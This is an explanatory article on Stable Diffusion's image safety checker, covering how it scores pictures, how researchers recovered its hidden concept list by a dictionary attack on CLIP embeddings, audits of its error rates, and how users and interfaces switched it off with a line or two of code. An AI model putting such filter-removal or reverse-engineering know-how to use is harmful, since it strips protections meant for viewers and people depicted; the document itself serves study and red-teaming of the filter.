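# Removing the safety checker and safety guidance from openly released Stable Diffusion models

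## How Stable Diffusion makes an image and what was released in 2022

Stable Diffusion is a text-to-image model, which produces a picture to match a typed description called a prompt. Patrick Esser of the company Runway and Robin Rombach of a computer vision group at LMU Munich led its development, and Stability AI released it to the public on 22 August 2022. The files still carry the Munich group's older name, CompVis. Stable Diffusion is an open-weight model because anyone could download its weights, the learned numbers that determine what it can do. Users can run the model on their own computers and change its weights.

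Stability AI shipped the model with a safety checker, a separate classifier that replaced images it flagged as sexual with black ones. In November 2022, researchers published safety guidance, an optional method that steers an image away from unwanted content during generation. Users could switch off either one because of how the program divides the work of making an image between the model's weights and the ordinary code around them.

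### From a prompt to a picture

*Stable Diffusion with 🧨 Diffusers* (2022), a guide from Hugging Face, which hosted the model files, uses the prompt "a photograph of an astronaut riding a horse" as its running example. Stable Diffusion 1.4, the publicly released version, first splits the prompt into tokens (words and pieces of words), pads the list to a fixed length and passes it to a text encoder. The encoder produces a table with 77 rows, one for each token position, and 768 numbers in each row.

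The developers took this encoder ready-made from CLIP, a pair of networks from OpenAI, one for images and one for text. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained the pair on 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Each round of training used a batch of N images and their N texts, which gives N² possible pairings, only N of them correct. Training moved the correct pairs closer together in a shared space and the N² − N incorrect ones further apart. A CLIP embedding is the list of numbers that gives the position of an image or phrase in that space.

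"Close" here means a high cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists, divided by the product of the lists' lengths as vectors. The highest possible value is 1, for lists that point in exactly the same direction. The toy lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) each have length 5, so their similarity is 24 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96, and they point in almost the same direction. The similarity of (3, 4) and (−4, 3) is 0.

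CLIP can sort pictures into categories it was not trained to recognise by comparing a picture's embedding with the embeddings of the category names in this space. In tests by Radford and colleagues, CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet benchmark without using any of the benchmark's 1.28 million training examples. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder to prepare the prompt and its image encoder in the safety checker, which compares the finished picture with a fixed list of concepts.

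After processing the text, the program generates a block of random numbers, called noise, with four numbers at each of 64 × 64 positions. The later steps clean up this block. The same random seed, prompt and settings produce the same picture every time. The block is a latent, a compressed representation of an image. It contains 16,384 numbers, one forty-eighth of the 786,432 in a finished picture of 512 × 512 pixels with three colour values per pixel.

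*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, by Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), proposed running diffusion on latents instead of pixels. They observed that most of the bits in a digital image record detail that people barely perceive, yet earlier diffusion models used computation on every pixel. Training the strongest of those models took the equivalent of 150 to 1,000 days on one V100, a data-centre graphics chip. Rombach and colleagues first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into latents and restores them with little visible loss. They then ran the diffusion process, which takes the most computation, on the latents.

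Most of the computation happens in the U-Net, a network with 860 million parameters by CompVis's count, which predicts the noise in a noisy latent. In training, the developers took the latent of a real image, mixed in random noise ε, and had the U-Net predict ε from the mixture and the caption. Training minimized the squared error, ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, caption)‖², where z_t is the latent at noise level t and ε_θ is the network's prediction. The caption enters through cross-attention. At several depths in the U-Net, each position in the latent computes a weight for every row of the encoded text and takes in a mixture of the rows in those proportions. For example, a patch that is turning into a horse can draw mostly on the word "horse".

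A single guess from pure noise would be poor, so the program removes the noise in small steps. After each prediction, a short calculation called the scheduler subtracts part of the predicted noise, and the slightly cleaner latent goes back into the U-Net. The default is fifty rounds. When Hugging Face tried fifteen, the composition stayed the same, but the astronaut's suit and the shape of the horse came out wrong.

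At the end, the decoder half of the autoencoder turns the latent into pixels in one pass. The safety checker runs last because there is no finished picture for an image classifier to examine before then. It either lets the decoded picture through or replaces it with a black one. Hugging Face warned users that a black image might mean the checker had been triggered, and suggested changing the prompt or the seed if they thought this was a mistake.

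### Classifier-free guidance

One piece of the loop deserves a closer look, because safety guidance later built on it. The U-Net's plain predictions follow the prompt rather loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, described a way to tighten the grip. In every round the U-Net makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the program exaggerates the difference between them:

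guided prediction = unconditional + s × (conditional − unconditional)

The number s is the guidance scale. If the U-Net predicts 0.20 for one of the latent's 16,384 numbers with the empty prompt and 0.30 with the astronaut prompt, the prompt has shifted the prediction by 0.10. With s = 0, the formula returns 0.20, and the prompt has no effect. With s = 1, it returns 0.30, the ordinary conditional prediction, and guidance has no effect. With s = 7.5, the default in Hugging Face's pipeline, it returns 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95.

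The version above comes from *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2023), which introduced safety guidance. Ho and Salimans wrote the rule as (1 + w) × conditional − w × unconditional, which is equivalent when s = 1 + w.

Classifier-free guidance is named in contrast to an earlier method, which used a separate image classifier to pull the picture towards the desired label. That classifier had to be trained separately on noisy images. Ho and Salimans removed the need for it by blanking out the label at random for a fraction of the training examples, so that one network learned to predict noise both with and without a label. Stable Diffusion's developers did the same with text, dropping it for 10% of the training in versions 1.3 and 1.4, according to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*. These were the last two of the four checkpoints (saved files of weights) in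 the series.

In Ho and Salimans's tests on small ImageNet pictures, stronger guidance made individual pictures clearer but the collection less varied. They used two standard scores. The Inception score, which is higher when a classifier can label the pictures with confidence, rose from about 54 without guidance to 260 at w = 4. FID measures how far a collection of generated pictures is from a collection of real ones, so lower is better. It first improved from 1.8 to 1.55, then worsened to 26. For Stable Diffusion, Hugging Face recommended values of s between 7 and 8.5.

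"Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance" describes the method's great practical advantage as its simplicity, since it takes a one-line change to the training code and another to the sampling code. The paper also suggests that subtracting a prediction, as the formula does with the unconditional one, might be useful elsewhere. Safety guidance uses the same idea by subtracting a prediction for unwanted content. The U-Net supplies the predictions, but the formula and the value of s are in the program that calls it, so safety guidance depends on that program.

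### Weights and sampling code

The weights of the text encoder, the U-Net and the autoencoder are files of numbers. Nobody can read through them to find the part that produces horses, for example, so changing what they can draw takes further training or some other calculation on the numbers. The sampling code, or pipeline, is a program that a person can read. It generates the noise, calls the U-Net, applies the guidance formula, runs the scheduler and calls the decoder. If its author included the step, it then passes the image to the safety checker.

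The safety checker is easy to mistake for part of the image-making model because it has its own weights. But CompVis kept those weights in a separate folder of the version 1.4 release, and the U-Net produces the same images with or without that folder. Hugging Face's guide mentioned a content filter "built inside the model", which is fair if "the model" means the whole package but misleading about the part that makes the image. The same guide later shows how to assemble a pipeline by hand, from the text encoder through the U-Net and the decoder to a viewable image, without loading the checker. *Understanding pipelines, models and schedulers*, a page of Hugging Face's official documentation, describes the pipeline as a bundle that exists for convenience and that users may take apart.

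Control over an image generator depends on whose computer runs it. On a hosted service, the company holds both the weights and the sampling code. The user sends in a prompt, receives a picture, and can rephrase the prompt or use another tool if they dislike the filter. In the summer of 2022, Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 worked only in this way. OpenAI could therefore screen prompts before generating anything and prohibit realistic pictures of real people. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) contrasted these two restrictions with the open model. Both are technically unremarkable, and they held because users had no copy of the program to edit.

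Users who run Stable Diffusion on their own computers can change both the sampling code and the weights. Changing the code only requires editing text, while changing the weights requires training, which takes examples and computing time. A safeguard in the code is therefore easier to remove than one in the weights, and in August 2022 the safety checker was in the code.

Stability AI offered Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, DreamStudio, where it controlled the pipeline, and also gave away the weights for anyone to run elsewhere. In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, Willison (2022) wrote on his software blog that the crucial difference from DALL-E was that "they released the whole thing".

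### Explicit training images and consumer hardware

None of this would have mattered much if the weights had been unable to produce sexual images. They could, because such images were in the training data. The developers trained on parts of LAION-5B, a collection of captioned pictures from the web that the German nonprofit LAION had assembled. The English portion alone contains more than 2.32 billion pairs of image and text. LAION had labelled the material it considered potentially inappropriate but left it in, so that users of the collection could decide for themselves and researchers could study it. As Schramowski and colleagues recount, Stable Diffusion's developers decided to keep the labelled images. Other groups with similar worries about their data had withheld their models, offered them only behind guardrails, or filtered the training images before publishing. (Stability AI turned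 to filtering for a later version.)

The developers at CompVis stated on the model card, the information sheet published with the model, that the training dataset "contains adult material" and that the model was not fit for use in products without additional safety mechanisms.

Schramowski and colleagues tested how this material affected the output. They prompted Stable Diffusion with the name of a nationality or country followed by the word "body", for 50 countries, and generated 100 images for each. An automatic nudity detector flagged 35% of the images on average, and more than 75% for Japan. The training data had a similar bias. Among the 100 training images closest to "japanese body" in CLIP's space, 90% showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22% across the countries. The prompts were ambiguous, and a person who types "body" may half expect bare skin. But nobody had asked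 for nudity, and its frequency varied with the nationality in the prompt, which suggests that the training data was the source. The result also helps explain why an ordinary user might have wanted a filter.

The second condition was that the model could run on consumer hardware. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* lists a memory requirement of under 10 gigabytes on a consumer graphics card and a generation time of a few seconds per image. By the public release, the memory requirement had fallen to 6.9 gigabytes. The weights for the U-Net's 860 million parameters and the text encoder's 123 million take up only about 3.9 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter.

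CompVis reported that training the weights took 150,000 chip-hours on 256 A100 chips, or more than three weeks of continuous running. Few private users could have repeated that, but they could download the finished weights. Once the file was on a home computer, they could make pictures without connecting to any company's server, so no company handled the prompt or the result.

### The releases of 10 and 22 August

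Stability AI released the model in two stages. On 10 August 2022 it let researchers request access to the weights and promised a public release soon. More than 10,000 beta testers were already making 1.7 million images a day. ETCentric's news item *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (18 August 2022) reported that just over a thousand researchers had access, and that the model lacked the filters that kept DALL-E 2 from depicting public figures or content that OpenAI deemed too toxic.

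The restriction to researchers failed. The trade publication ActuIA reported that the model leaked online before the public release, and that users of the forum 4chan made nude images with it. The safety checker was never part of the weights that generate images, so a copy from a week later would have served the same purpose.

On 19 August, von Platen (2022), one of the developers of Hugging Face's Diffusers library, changed the original sampling script to run the checker on each decoded picture before saving it. The version 1.4 files included the checker's weights from 20 August. Rando and colleagues, who traced the change through the code's public history, stressed that the release had no filter for the first nine days of the twelve-day research stage. They saw value in staged releases because these let outsiders learn a model's limits before everyone has it, but outsiders had only three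 days to study the filter.

The code and model card had been public since 10 August. The weights followed on 22 August, under a licence (OpenRAIL-M) that made users responsible for using the model legally and ethically. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* introduced the checker as an "AI-based Safety Classifier included by default in the overall software package", meant to remove "outputs that may not be desired by the model user". The company said users could readily adjust the checker's parameters and invited suggestions for improving it.

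The description presents the checker as a convenience for users, who might ask for a beach scene and not want a nude. On that understanding, a user who wants nudity and turns the checker off is not bypassing a protection. The description does not consider the people whose likeness might appear in a picture. The model card also focused on viewers when it listed "Sexual content without consent of the people who might see it" as misuse. It also listed impersonating individuals without their consent, but the release included no mechanism against that, and Rando and colleagues found that the model would make realistic pictures of real people without restriction.

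In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, natolambert, a contributor to the version 1.4 page, proposed firmer wording for the model card, stating that the model was intended to be used with the safety checker. natolambert also proposed explaining that the checker compared finished images with a built-in list of NSFW ("not safe for work") concepts, and that its makers had deliberately hidden the list to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer.

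## How the safety checker decides which images to black out

The safety checker is mostly CLIP. Its developers used OpenAI's image encoder unchanged instead of training a new network on explicit pictures. They added the embeddings of twenty short phrases, a cutoff for each phrase, and a few lines of arithmetic to compare a finished picture with the phrases. They kept the list of phrases hidden. Each embedding has 768 numbers, so the embeddings and cutoffs total 15,380 numbers, compared with 860 million in the U-Net.

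### Scoring a picture

The program resizes the decoded picture, adjusts its pixel values to resemble those in CLIP's training data, and passes it through the image encoder, which returns an embedding. Seventeen of the stored phrases can get a picture blocked, including "nude", "sex" and "porn". CLIP was trained to give pictures embeddings close to those of their captions, so a picture of a naked person should have an embedding closer to that of "nude" than a picture of a horse would.

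Hugging Face's *safety_checker.py*, the file that contains the procedure, measures nearness by cosine similarity. (The function that does this has the name "cosine_distance", which is confusing, since a distance would get smaller as two things became more alike.) For each of the seventeen concepts the program then computes

score = similarity − threshold + adjustment

and rounds the result to three decimal places. The threshold is the cutoff for that concept. The adjustment is 0 unless the picture resembles a child.

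Boykis's blog post *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter* quotes the lines of code that act on these scores. If any of the seventeen is above 0, the program turns the picture black by setting every pixel to zero. It does not add up or average the scores, so a picture that comes close to all seventeen thresholds but crosses none still passes.

For example, a picture might have a similarity of 0.185 to "nude". The threshold for "nude" is 0.19, so the score is 0.185 − 0.19 = −0.005. The picture passes if none of the other sixteen scores is positive.

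Because of the rounding, a picture that is 0.0004 over a threshold scores 0.000 and passes. The same file has a second version of the procedure, for models converted to the ONNX exchange format, which skips the rounding and would black out that picture.

The thresholds run from 0.18 to 0.22, and nine of the seventeen are 0.19. CLIP was trained only to bring a picture closer to its own caption than to other captions, so two embeddings can match even when their similarity is far below the maximum of 1. At 0.19, they point about 79 degrees apart. For the same reason, there is no natural cutoff, and somebody has to pick one. In the model-card text, natolambert calls the thresholds "hand-engineered", but also mistakenly describes the checker as comparing a "class probability". The scores are not probabilities, so a score of 0.005 does not mean a 0.5% chance.

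### The three "special care" concepts

The remaining three phrases, which the code labels "special care" concepts, all describe children. The program scores them first, each against its own threshold of 0.19, 0.20 or 0.22. If one or more of the three scores are positive, the program sets the adjustment to 0.01 and keeps it at that value while it scores the seventeen main concepts.

Suppose that the picture from the example also resembles a child closely enough to trigger the adjustment. Its score for "nude" is now 0.185 − 0.19 + 0.01 = +0.005, and the program blacks it out. With invented similarities for two more concepts, the calculation looks like this:

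| Concept | Threshold | Similarity | Score | Score with adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sexual | 0.18 | 0.150 | −0.030 | −0.020 |
| nude | 0.19 | 0.185 | −0.005 | +0.005 |
| sex | 0.21 | 0.170 | −0.040 | −0.030 |

The checker does not block a picture just because it seems to show a child. An ordinary school portrait triggers the adjustment but still passes if its similarity to every sexual concept stays low enough. In effect, the adjustment lowers all seventeen thresholds by 0.01, about a twentieth of their value. The developers explain in a code comment that a higher starting value would make the filter stronger but also block more harmless pictures. The special-care step applies that trade-off only to pictures that seem to show children.

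Rando and colleagues thought the two-level design was sensible in principle but this version was simplistic. The pseudocode in their appendix mistakenly sets the adjustment to 0 when a picture matches a special-care concept and to 0.01 when it does not, which would make the checker more lenient towards pictures of children. The main text of their paper and the code that Boykis quotes both have this step the right way round.

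### Recovering the hidden phrases

The code was public, so anyone could read the checker's calculations. But the developers had published the phrases only as embeddings, and there is no simple formula for turning an embedding back into words.

In October 2022 Rando and colleagues recovered them with a method that password thieves use. A careful website stores a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is a scrambled string that is easy to compute from the password but very hard to reverse. A thief with a copy of the hashes can hash a long list of likely passwords and look for matches, which security researchers call a dictionary attack. It succeeds when the true password is on the list, and the words that somebody would choose for a nudity filter are not hard to guess.

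CLIP embeddings are also easier to attack than real hashes because related words have similar embeddings. If a wrong guess is close to the target, an attacker can use it to choose the next guess, which isn't possible with a hash.

The team first had to identify the version of CLIP the checker used, which the developers had not documented. They found it in code changes not yet merged into the main program. Their dictionary combined the 10,000 most common English words with profanities, body parts and the names of Reddit forums with more than 50,000 users. They ran each word through the text encoder and compared the result with the stored embeddings, where a similarity of 1 meant an exact match. When no word matched exactly, they looked at the ten closest and tried combinations by hand, which is how they found "explicit content". The computation took about a minute on a graphics card that anyone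 could rent for less than a dollar.

This gave them 15 of the 17 main concepts exactly. Their best guesses for the other two had similarities of 0.93 and 0.95 with the stored embeddings. They also matched two of the three special-care concepts exactly, and their best guess for the third had a similarity of 0.94.

After the paper came out, someone told the team that the plain list of concepts was already online in a LAION code repository. The repository did not mention Stable Diffusion or explain what the list was for. The list confirmed the team's exact matches and supplied the phrases it had not matched exactly. For instance, one main concept described a naked child, where the team had guessed a naked person. LAION listed five special-care concepts but Stable Diffusion used three, and the difference remained unexplained. The Stable Diffusion developers had not pointed to the repository even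 when a user asked them what the hidden concepts were.

### What the list left out, and what it caught by mistake

All seventeen concepts in the recovered list concern nudity or sex, so the checker apparently detected nothing else. A reader on the discussion page for natolambert's model-card text asked for at least broad hints about what it detected besides nudity.

Before they recovered the phrases, Rando and colleagues asked the model for pictures of killing and starvation, and the checker blocked none of them. It also let through violent pictures of children. The special-care adjustment could not prevent this, since it only raises the scores for sexual concepts, and those scores start low for a violent picture without nudity. Explicit sexual images could also pass, although the checker's only purpose was to block them.

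The checker also makes the opposite error. The team generated images of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, using fifteen different seeds, and the checker blacked out eight of the fifteen, though none was explicit. It blocked nothing when they put Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman" in the same scene. All eight blocked images crossed the threshold for "nsfw", and some also crossed those for "uncensored" and "18+".

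One prompt and fifteen pictures are too few to estimate an error rate, but the contrast with the other names is hard to attribute to the swimsuit. Trump's picture apparently sits near "nsfw" in CLIP's embedding space for reasons unrelated to bare skin. The checker has no training of its own to correct such associations, so the ones CLIP learned from the web directly affect which images it blacks out. The team also reported abstract pictures, shared by a Twitter user, that matched both a special-care concept and "nude".

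A user who gets a black square cannot easily find out why, because the program calculates a score for every concept but returns only the pictures and a yes-or-no flag for each one. The checker blacked out an illustration of dolphins that Boykis was making for a post about embeddings, and she could only guess that the picture was close to one of the sexual terms. She had worked on content moderation, where lists of forbidden terms can be enormous, and she expected the list of seventeen to grow. Rando and colleagues published an online notebook that runs the checker on any picture and names the concepts it matched.

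### The argument over hiding the list

The developers gave two reasons for keeping the list secret. In the model card, they said a hidden list would be harder to reverse-engineer. When Rando and colleagues sent their findings to the Stable Diffusion team and to the people who had built the model into Hugging Face's software, the developers added that they wanted to spare users from reading explicit terms. They also conceded that the filter was far from perfect.

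Less than a minute of computing was enough to defeat the first reason. The second is stronger, because the list is unpleasant to read and the model's users included children. Rando and colleagues called it a valid point but thought the drawbacks of secrecy outweighed it. It also seems that the list could have gone behind a content warning, as they did with the links to their own example images.

Their main argument comes from computer security, where a principle dating to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883 holds that a system should stay secure even if everybody knows how it works. They applied it to people who build products on top of a model. A company making a drawing app for schools, for example, could not have learned from the checker's documentation that violent pictures would pass. If it had known which concepts the checker blocked, it could have added a second filter. Secrecy also makes a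 filter easy to misuse, because a hidden list could include political topics and users would see only black squares. The team made the same complaint about OpenAI, which had described DALL-E 2's filter in general terms without giving the exact concepts.

They wanted developers to document their safeguards openly, keep a public record of known failures and name a contact for people who find new ones. (They also advised curating the training data.)

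A published list probably helps people get round the filter a little. For this checker that mattered little, because anyone who ran the model at home could leave the checker out altogether. Only people who meant to keep the checker needed the documentation.

The confusion continued until at least June 2024, when Leu, Nakashima and Garcia wrote in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* that nobody had revealed the seventeen concepts, although the recovered list had appeared twenty months earlier. The checker had flagged photographs of sausages, bananas and donuts, so they inferred that some of the unknown concepts must stand for things of a similar shape. The inference was sound, because the recovered list includes words for genitals, but the list had already made it unnecessary.

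### How accurate the checker is

Leu and colleagues measured how often the checker wrongly blocks pictures by running it on three collections of real photographs that they assumed were free of NSFW material. In PASS, which contains no people, it flagged 131 of 11,685 pictures, or 1.1%. It flagged 1.2% of MSCOCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and 4.7% of Google Conceptual Captions (GCC), which Google gathered from the web with looser rules.

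Beta testers generated 1.7 million images a day. At that volume, a 1.1% error rate would mean about 19,000 wrongly blacked-out images daily. The true figure could be much higher or lower, because generated images differ from photographs.

The same audit covered two other classifiers. A conventional image network made fewer mistakes than the checker on all three collections. A classifier that LAION had trained on top of CLIP flagged only one picture in PASS but 7.5% of those in GCC, where it flagged 18.5% of the pictures of women and 0.7% of those of men. The checker's rates for pictures of women and men were much closer, at 5.5% and 4.1% in GCC and practically equal in MSCOCO. It flagged pictures of people with lighter skin more often than those of people with darker skin (5.2% against 1.6% in GCC), but GCC had about eight times as many pictures of people with lighter skin.

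Age made a larger difference. In GCC the checker flagged 9.1% of the pictures of children up to 14, 6.8% for ages 15 to 29, and 4.0% for ages 30 to 64. (The paper's text describes the 15-to-29 group as the worst affected, but its table shows a higher rate for children.) Many of the flagged children were babies in diapers or without clothes. Leu and colleagues wrote that it was unclear why children were flagged more often. Their description of the checker omits the special-care concepts, which probably explain part of the gap. When a picture resembles a child, the program raises all seventeen scores, and as a result it flags some harmless baby photographs.

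The audit could not say how many explicit pictures the checker misses, because the team had no reliable collection of such pictures and saw ethical problems in downloading one. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, built a test that covers both kinds of error. They collected about 10,000 images, some of them real pictures from LAION-5B and the rest AI-made pictures from Lexica, a gallery of Stable Diffusion output, and labelled them by hand. They scored each classifier by F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged pictures that really are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe pictures that the classifier flags. With P for precision and R for recall, F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R), and a perfect classifier scores 1. These are the results for sexual images:

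| Classifier | Real images | AI-made images | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 0.833 | 0.727 | 0.785 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 | 0.624 |
| NSFW_Detector | 0.783 | 0.678 | 0.738 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 | 0.757 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.796 | 0.757 | 0.777 |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 | 0.780 |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 | 0.847 |

The first four are small, specialised classifiers, and the last three are general models that answer questions about pictures. The safety checker, which uses twenty phrases and some subtraction, did better overall than every other specialised classifier, including three trained on labelled pictures. Only OpenAI's GPT-4V clearly beat it, but GPT-4V cost about $20 and took about 50 minutes per thousand images, which would be impractical for a program that makes a picture in seconds.

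But the overall score overstates how well the checker does its job, which is to judge AI-generated pictures. On those, its score falls to 0.727, below all three general models and MultiHeaded. Qu and colleagues attribute drops of this kind to differences in style and layout between generated pictures and photographs. MultiHeaded, which did better on generated pictures, was trained only on them. The labels are also uncertain, because the annotators reached only moderate agreement across the whole collection about what counted as unsafe.

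Such scores depend on how the test is set up. The developers of ShieldGemma 2, a newer classifier, reported an F1 of 64.2% on UnsafeBench's sexual images, according to *KidsNanny* (2026), which presents a moderation system for children's safety. *KidsNanny* tested the same classifier on 1,054 images and got 76.68%. It suggests that different cutoffs, instructions or selections of images may explain the difference. This twelve-point gap is wider than most of the gaps in the table, so the checker's 0.785 does not show that it performs better than ShieldGemma 2.

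The checker does much worse when "unsafe" covers more than sex. *DiffGuard* (El Khader, Al Bouzidi et al., 2024) compared filters on prompts that also included violent, disturbing, hateful and political material. The checker's precision was 0.59 and its recall 0.52, for an F1 of 0.55, so it missed nearly half of what the test counted as unsafe. MultiHeaded scored 0.82 on the same prompts, but it had some advantage because the same research project had produced both the classifier and the test. The team's own filter, also called DiffGuard, scored above 0.9 by checking the prompt rather than the image.

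Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) used a similarly broad definition in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, when they looked for a classifier to judge the output of newer image generators. Two people labelled 400 generated pictures as safe or unsafe. The checker matched their labels on 59.0% of the pictures, MultiHeaded on 73.5% and OpenAI's Moderation API, a hosted service, on 89.2%. Even a perfect nudity detector would have scored lower on both tests because it missed violent images, so the figures don't show how much of the checker's error came from misjudging nudity and how much from its narrow list. That distinction would hardly have mattered to a developer who wanted one filter for everything.

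Researchers still use the checker. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) used it as one of four automatic judges in a study of how unsafe training images affect a model's output. It flagged 1.18% of 1.5 million real photographs from the MONET collection. Two newer judges, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma, flagged similar shares (0.94% and 1.07%), while LlamaGuard-3 flagged 3.38%. Nobody had labelled the photographs by hand, so the rates show how strict each judge was but not which was right.

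## How users removed the checker and why

These error rates apply only when the checker runs. On a home computer it ran only if the user's program called it.

The safety checker examines the finished picture, and the pipeline replaces the picture with a black image if the checker flags it. No other step uses the checker's result, so the pipeline generates the same picture from the same prompt and seed without it. The pipeline does need the U-Net and the decoder to produce a usable picture.

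To remove the checker, a user only had to stop the program from calling it or make the program ignore its result. In *Is there a way to remove the NSFW filter?*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, users said the change took a line or two of code. One of them withheld the details because the model's authors had chosen to include a safety feature and the discussion was on their platform. Others described their edits.

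The checker examined only the final image, which also mattered to people who kept the checker. InvokeAI, a program for running Stable Diffusion at home, could show rough previews of a picture while the U-Net was still working on it. A user with previews switched on would therefore briefly see a coarse version of a picture before the checker blurred it. InvokeAI's *NSFW Checker*, a documentation page from 30 November 2022, advised users of the checker to turn the previews off.

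### From the first week to an official option

Public discussion of removing the checker began in the week of the release, when the blogger Andy Baio wrote in *Opening the Pandora's Box of AI Art* (2022) that it was on by default but "easily disabled". By November, Boykis was describing the downloadable model as having no safety filter and the version in Hugging Face's Diffusers library as having one. That was true of the weights, but CompVis's sampling script also included a filter, which ran unless the user changed the script.

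Companies could also leave the checker out. Lexica began as a search engine for Stable Diffusion images and later added an image generator. Schramowski and colleagues tested the generator with examples they knew the checker would withhold. Lexica produced the images, "apparently without any restrictions", and the team concluded that there seemed to be "an interest in deactivating this safety measure". They could see only the output, so they could not tell whether Lexica had removed the checker or loosened it, but visitors to the site had no part in the decision in either case.

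In October 2022 the Diffusers library gained an official way to run without the checker. Before that, people had been editing the library itself to disable it. A post in *Lesson 9 official topic*, a forum thread for students of a deep-learning course, announced the option the day after the new version came out, calling it "a simpler way to disable the safety filter". The post told readers to use it only for experiments and research, not in production services, demos or "anything facing the public", and warned that they might otherwise breach the licence they had accepted.

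The Diffusers release notes, which the software-security company Safety CLI reproduces, credit von Platen with "more customizable options for safety checker". He had also added the checker to CompVis's script in August. The two changes don't really conflict, because Diffusers is a toolkit for programmers, who were already removing the checker in less tidy ways, and an official option at least let the developers attach a warning.

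Six weeks later the default itself changed. Stability AI's official files for Stable Diffusion 2 did not include the checker, and the Diffusers software normally displays a warning when it is missing. On 24 November von Platen, under his username, altered the files to suppress that message (patrickvonplaten (2022), in *Make sure warning is not displayed for safety checker*). Somebody using version 2.1 later had the opposite problem from the users of August. In *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?*, this person asked how to get the checker back, and the answer was to add the one from version 1 by hand. (By then Stability AI was relying on filtered training images instead.)

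### What the popular interfaces did

Most people who ran the model at home used an interface someone else had built, a program with a text box and buttons, rather than writing their own pipeline. The interface's author therefore decided whether the checker ran for users who never looked at the settings.

One of the best-known interfaces was the web UI by a developer known as AUTOMATIC or AUTOMATIC1111. At first it had an option to filter NSFW content, which was off by default. AUTOMATIC later removed the option and its code in a change titled *remove NSFW filter and its dependency*, noting that anyone who still wanted the filter could find it among the extensions. The same change removed Diffusers from the interface's required software, apparently because only the checker had used it. The extension, *stable diffusion webui nsfw censor*, loads the original safety checker and turns flagged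 pictures into black squares.

Users of the web UI did not have to remove anything. Anyone who installed it generated images without a filter, even if they had never heard of one.

InvokeAI kept the checker but let users choose whether to use it. According to the November documentation, its installer asked whether the checker should be on by default, and users could change their answer at any time. The program blurred flagged pictures and put a warning icon on top instead of replacing them with a black square. A later version of the page, *Invisible Watermark and the NSFW Checker*, describes an on-off switch in the web interface's settings. The team preferred the name "NSFW checker" to "safety checker" because the classifier flagged some innocent pictures and frequently missed violent ones.

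People who ran public demos had less freedom. In *Remove censorship*, a thread attached to one such demo on Hugging Face, a visitor complained that it would not produce even a harmless picture of a girl in a swimsuit. The owner replied that the demo would not exist without the filter. Another participant pointed out that other demos there ran without one, and somebody else had already made a private copy of this one and adjusted it. The owner could not keep the filter in such copies.

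Users could leave the checker out of their own programs without asking anyone, but some also wanted to change the default for other people. Waifu Diffusion was a popular retrained version of Stable Diffusion whose files still included the checker. IlyaEfimov (2022) on 25 November, Arunn (2022) on 4 December and yoriy0 (2022) on 17 December each proposed that its maintainers delete the checker, all under the title *Delete safety_checker*. The first proposal closed the same day without being adopted, and the other two stayed open with the notice "Cannot merge".

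### Why people turned it off

False alarms were the most common complaint in the Hugging Face discussion. One user got black squares for geometric shapes and fractals. Another got one for an astronaut on a horse, the example prompt in Hugging Face's own guide. A third asked for the sun wearing sunglasses and reported warnings on almost every prompt. That rate is far above the 1% to 5% that Leu and colleagues measured on ordinary photographs, so this user may have had a technical fault or an unusual run of prompts. A thread about removing a filter also attracts people annoyed by it, so it is weak evidence of how often the checker went wrong for everyone else.

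The person who started the thread instead asked how anyone could study what the model produced if the software hid some of it. The model card listed research into the model's limitations and biases among its intended uses. The objection is fair, because a researcher who measures how often a model makes nude pictures needs to count them.

Another participant suggested a compromise in which the program would report the checker's scores and let people make the filter stronger or weaker, down to a minimum that would still stop the worst content. This user posted the scores for two pictures that the checker had not blocked. The highest of the seventeen scores was −0.033 for one picture and −0.023 for the other, so both would have passed even with the extra 0.01 that the checker adds when a picture resembles a child. Stability AI had said at the release that users could readily adjust the parameters,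 but this user was asking for a convenient way to do it. Users could have removed the minimum too, since it would have been part of a program they could edit.

The clearest professional case comes from radiology. In *RoentGen*, Chambon, Bluethgen and colleagues (2022) retrained Stable Diffusion on chest X-rays and radiologists' reports on them, so that it could generate a convincing X-ray from a phrase naming a disease. Hospitals have few well-labelled X-rays to share, and synthetic ones can help train other software. A diagnostic classifier improved by 5% when the team trained it on both real and synthetic images.

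The team disabled the checker because they found that it had "a high false-positive rate for medical prompts". They gave no figure or explanation, but CLIP may have mistaken chest X-rays for nudity. Two team members listed Stability AI as their employer or affiliation, so people connected with the company that had shipped the checker were turning it off within about three months. The checker seems to have had little use here, because nobody browsing for pictures would have been shocked by the output, and every false positive would have put a black square among the training images.

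Schramowski and colleagues also chose not to use the checker when they measured how well safety guidance worked. Its high false-positive rate made it unsuitable for their "nuanced image editing", where they needed to know whether a small change had made a picture acceptable and false alarms would have distorted the results. They still thought it suitable for warning users and for keeping potentially inappropriate pictures off the screen, since a casual user who gets a false alarm loses only one picture and can try again.

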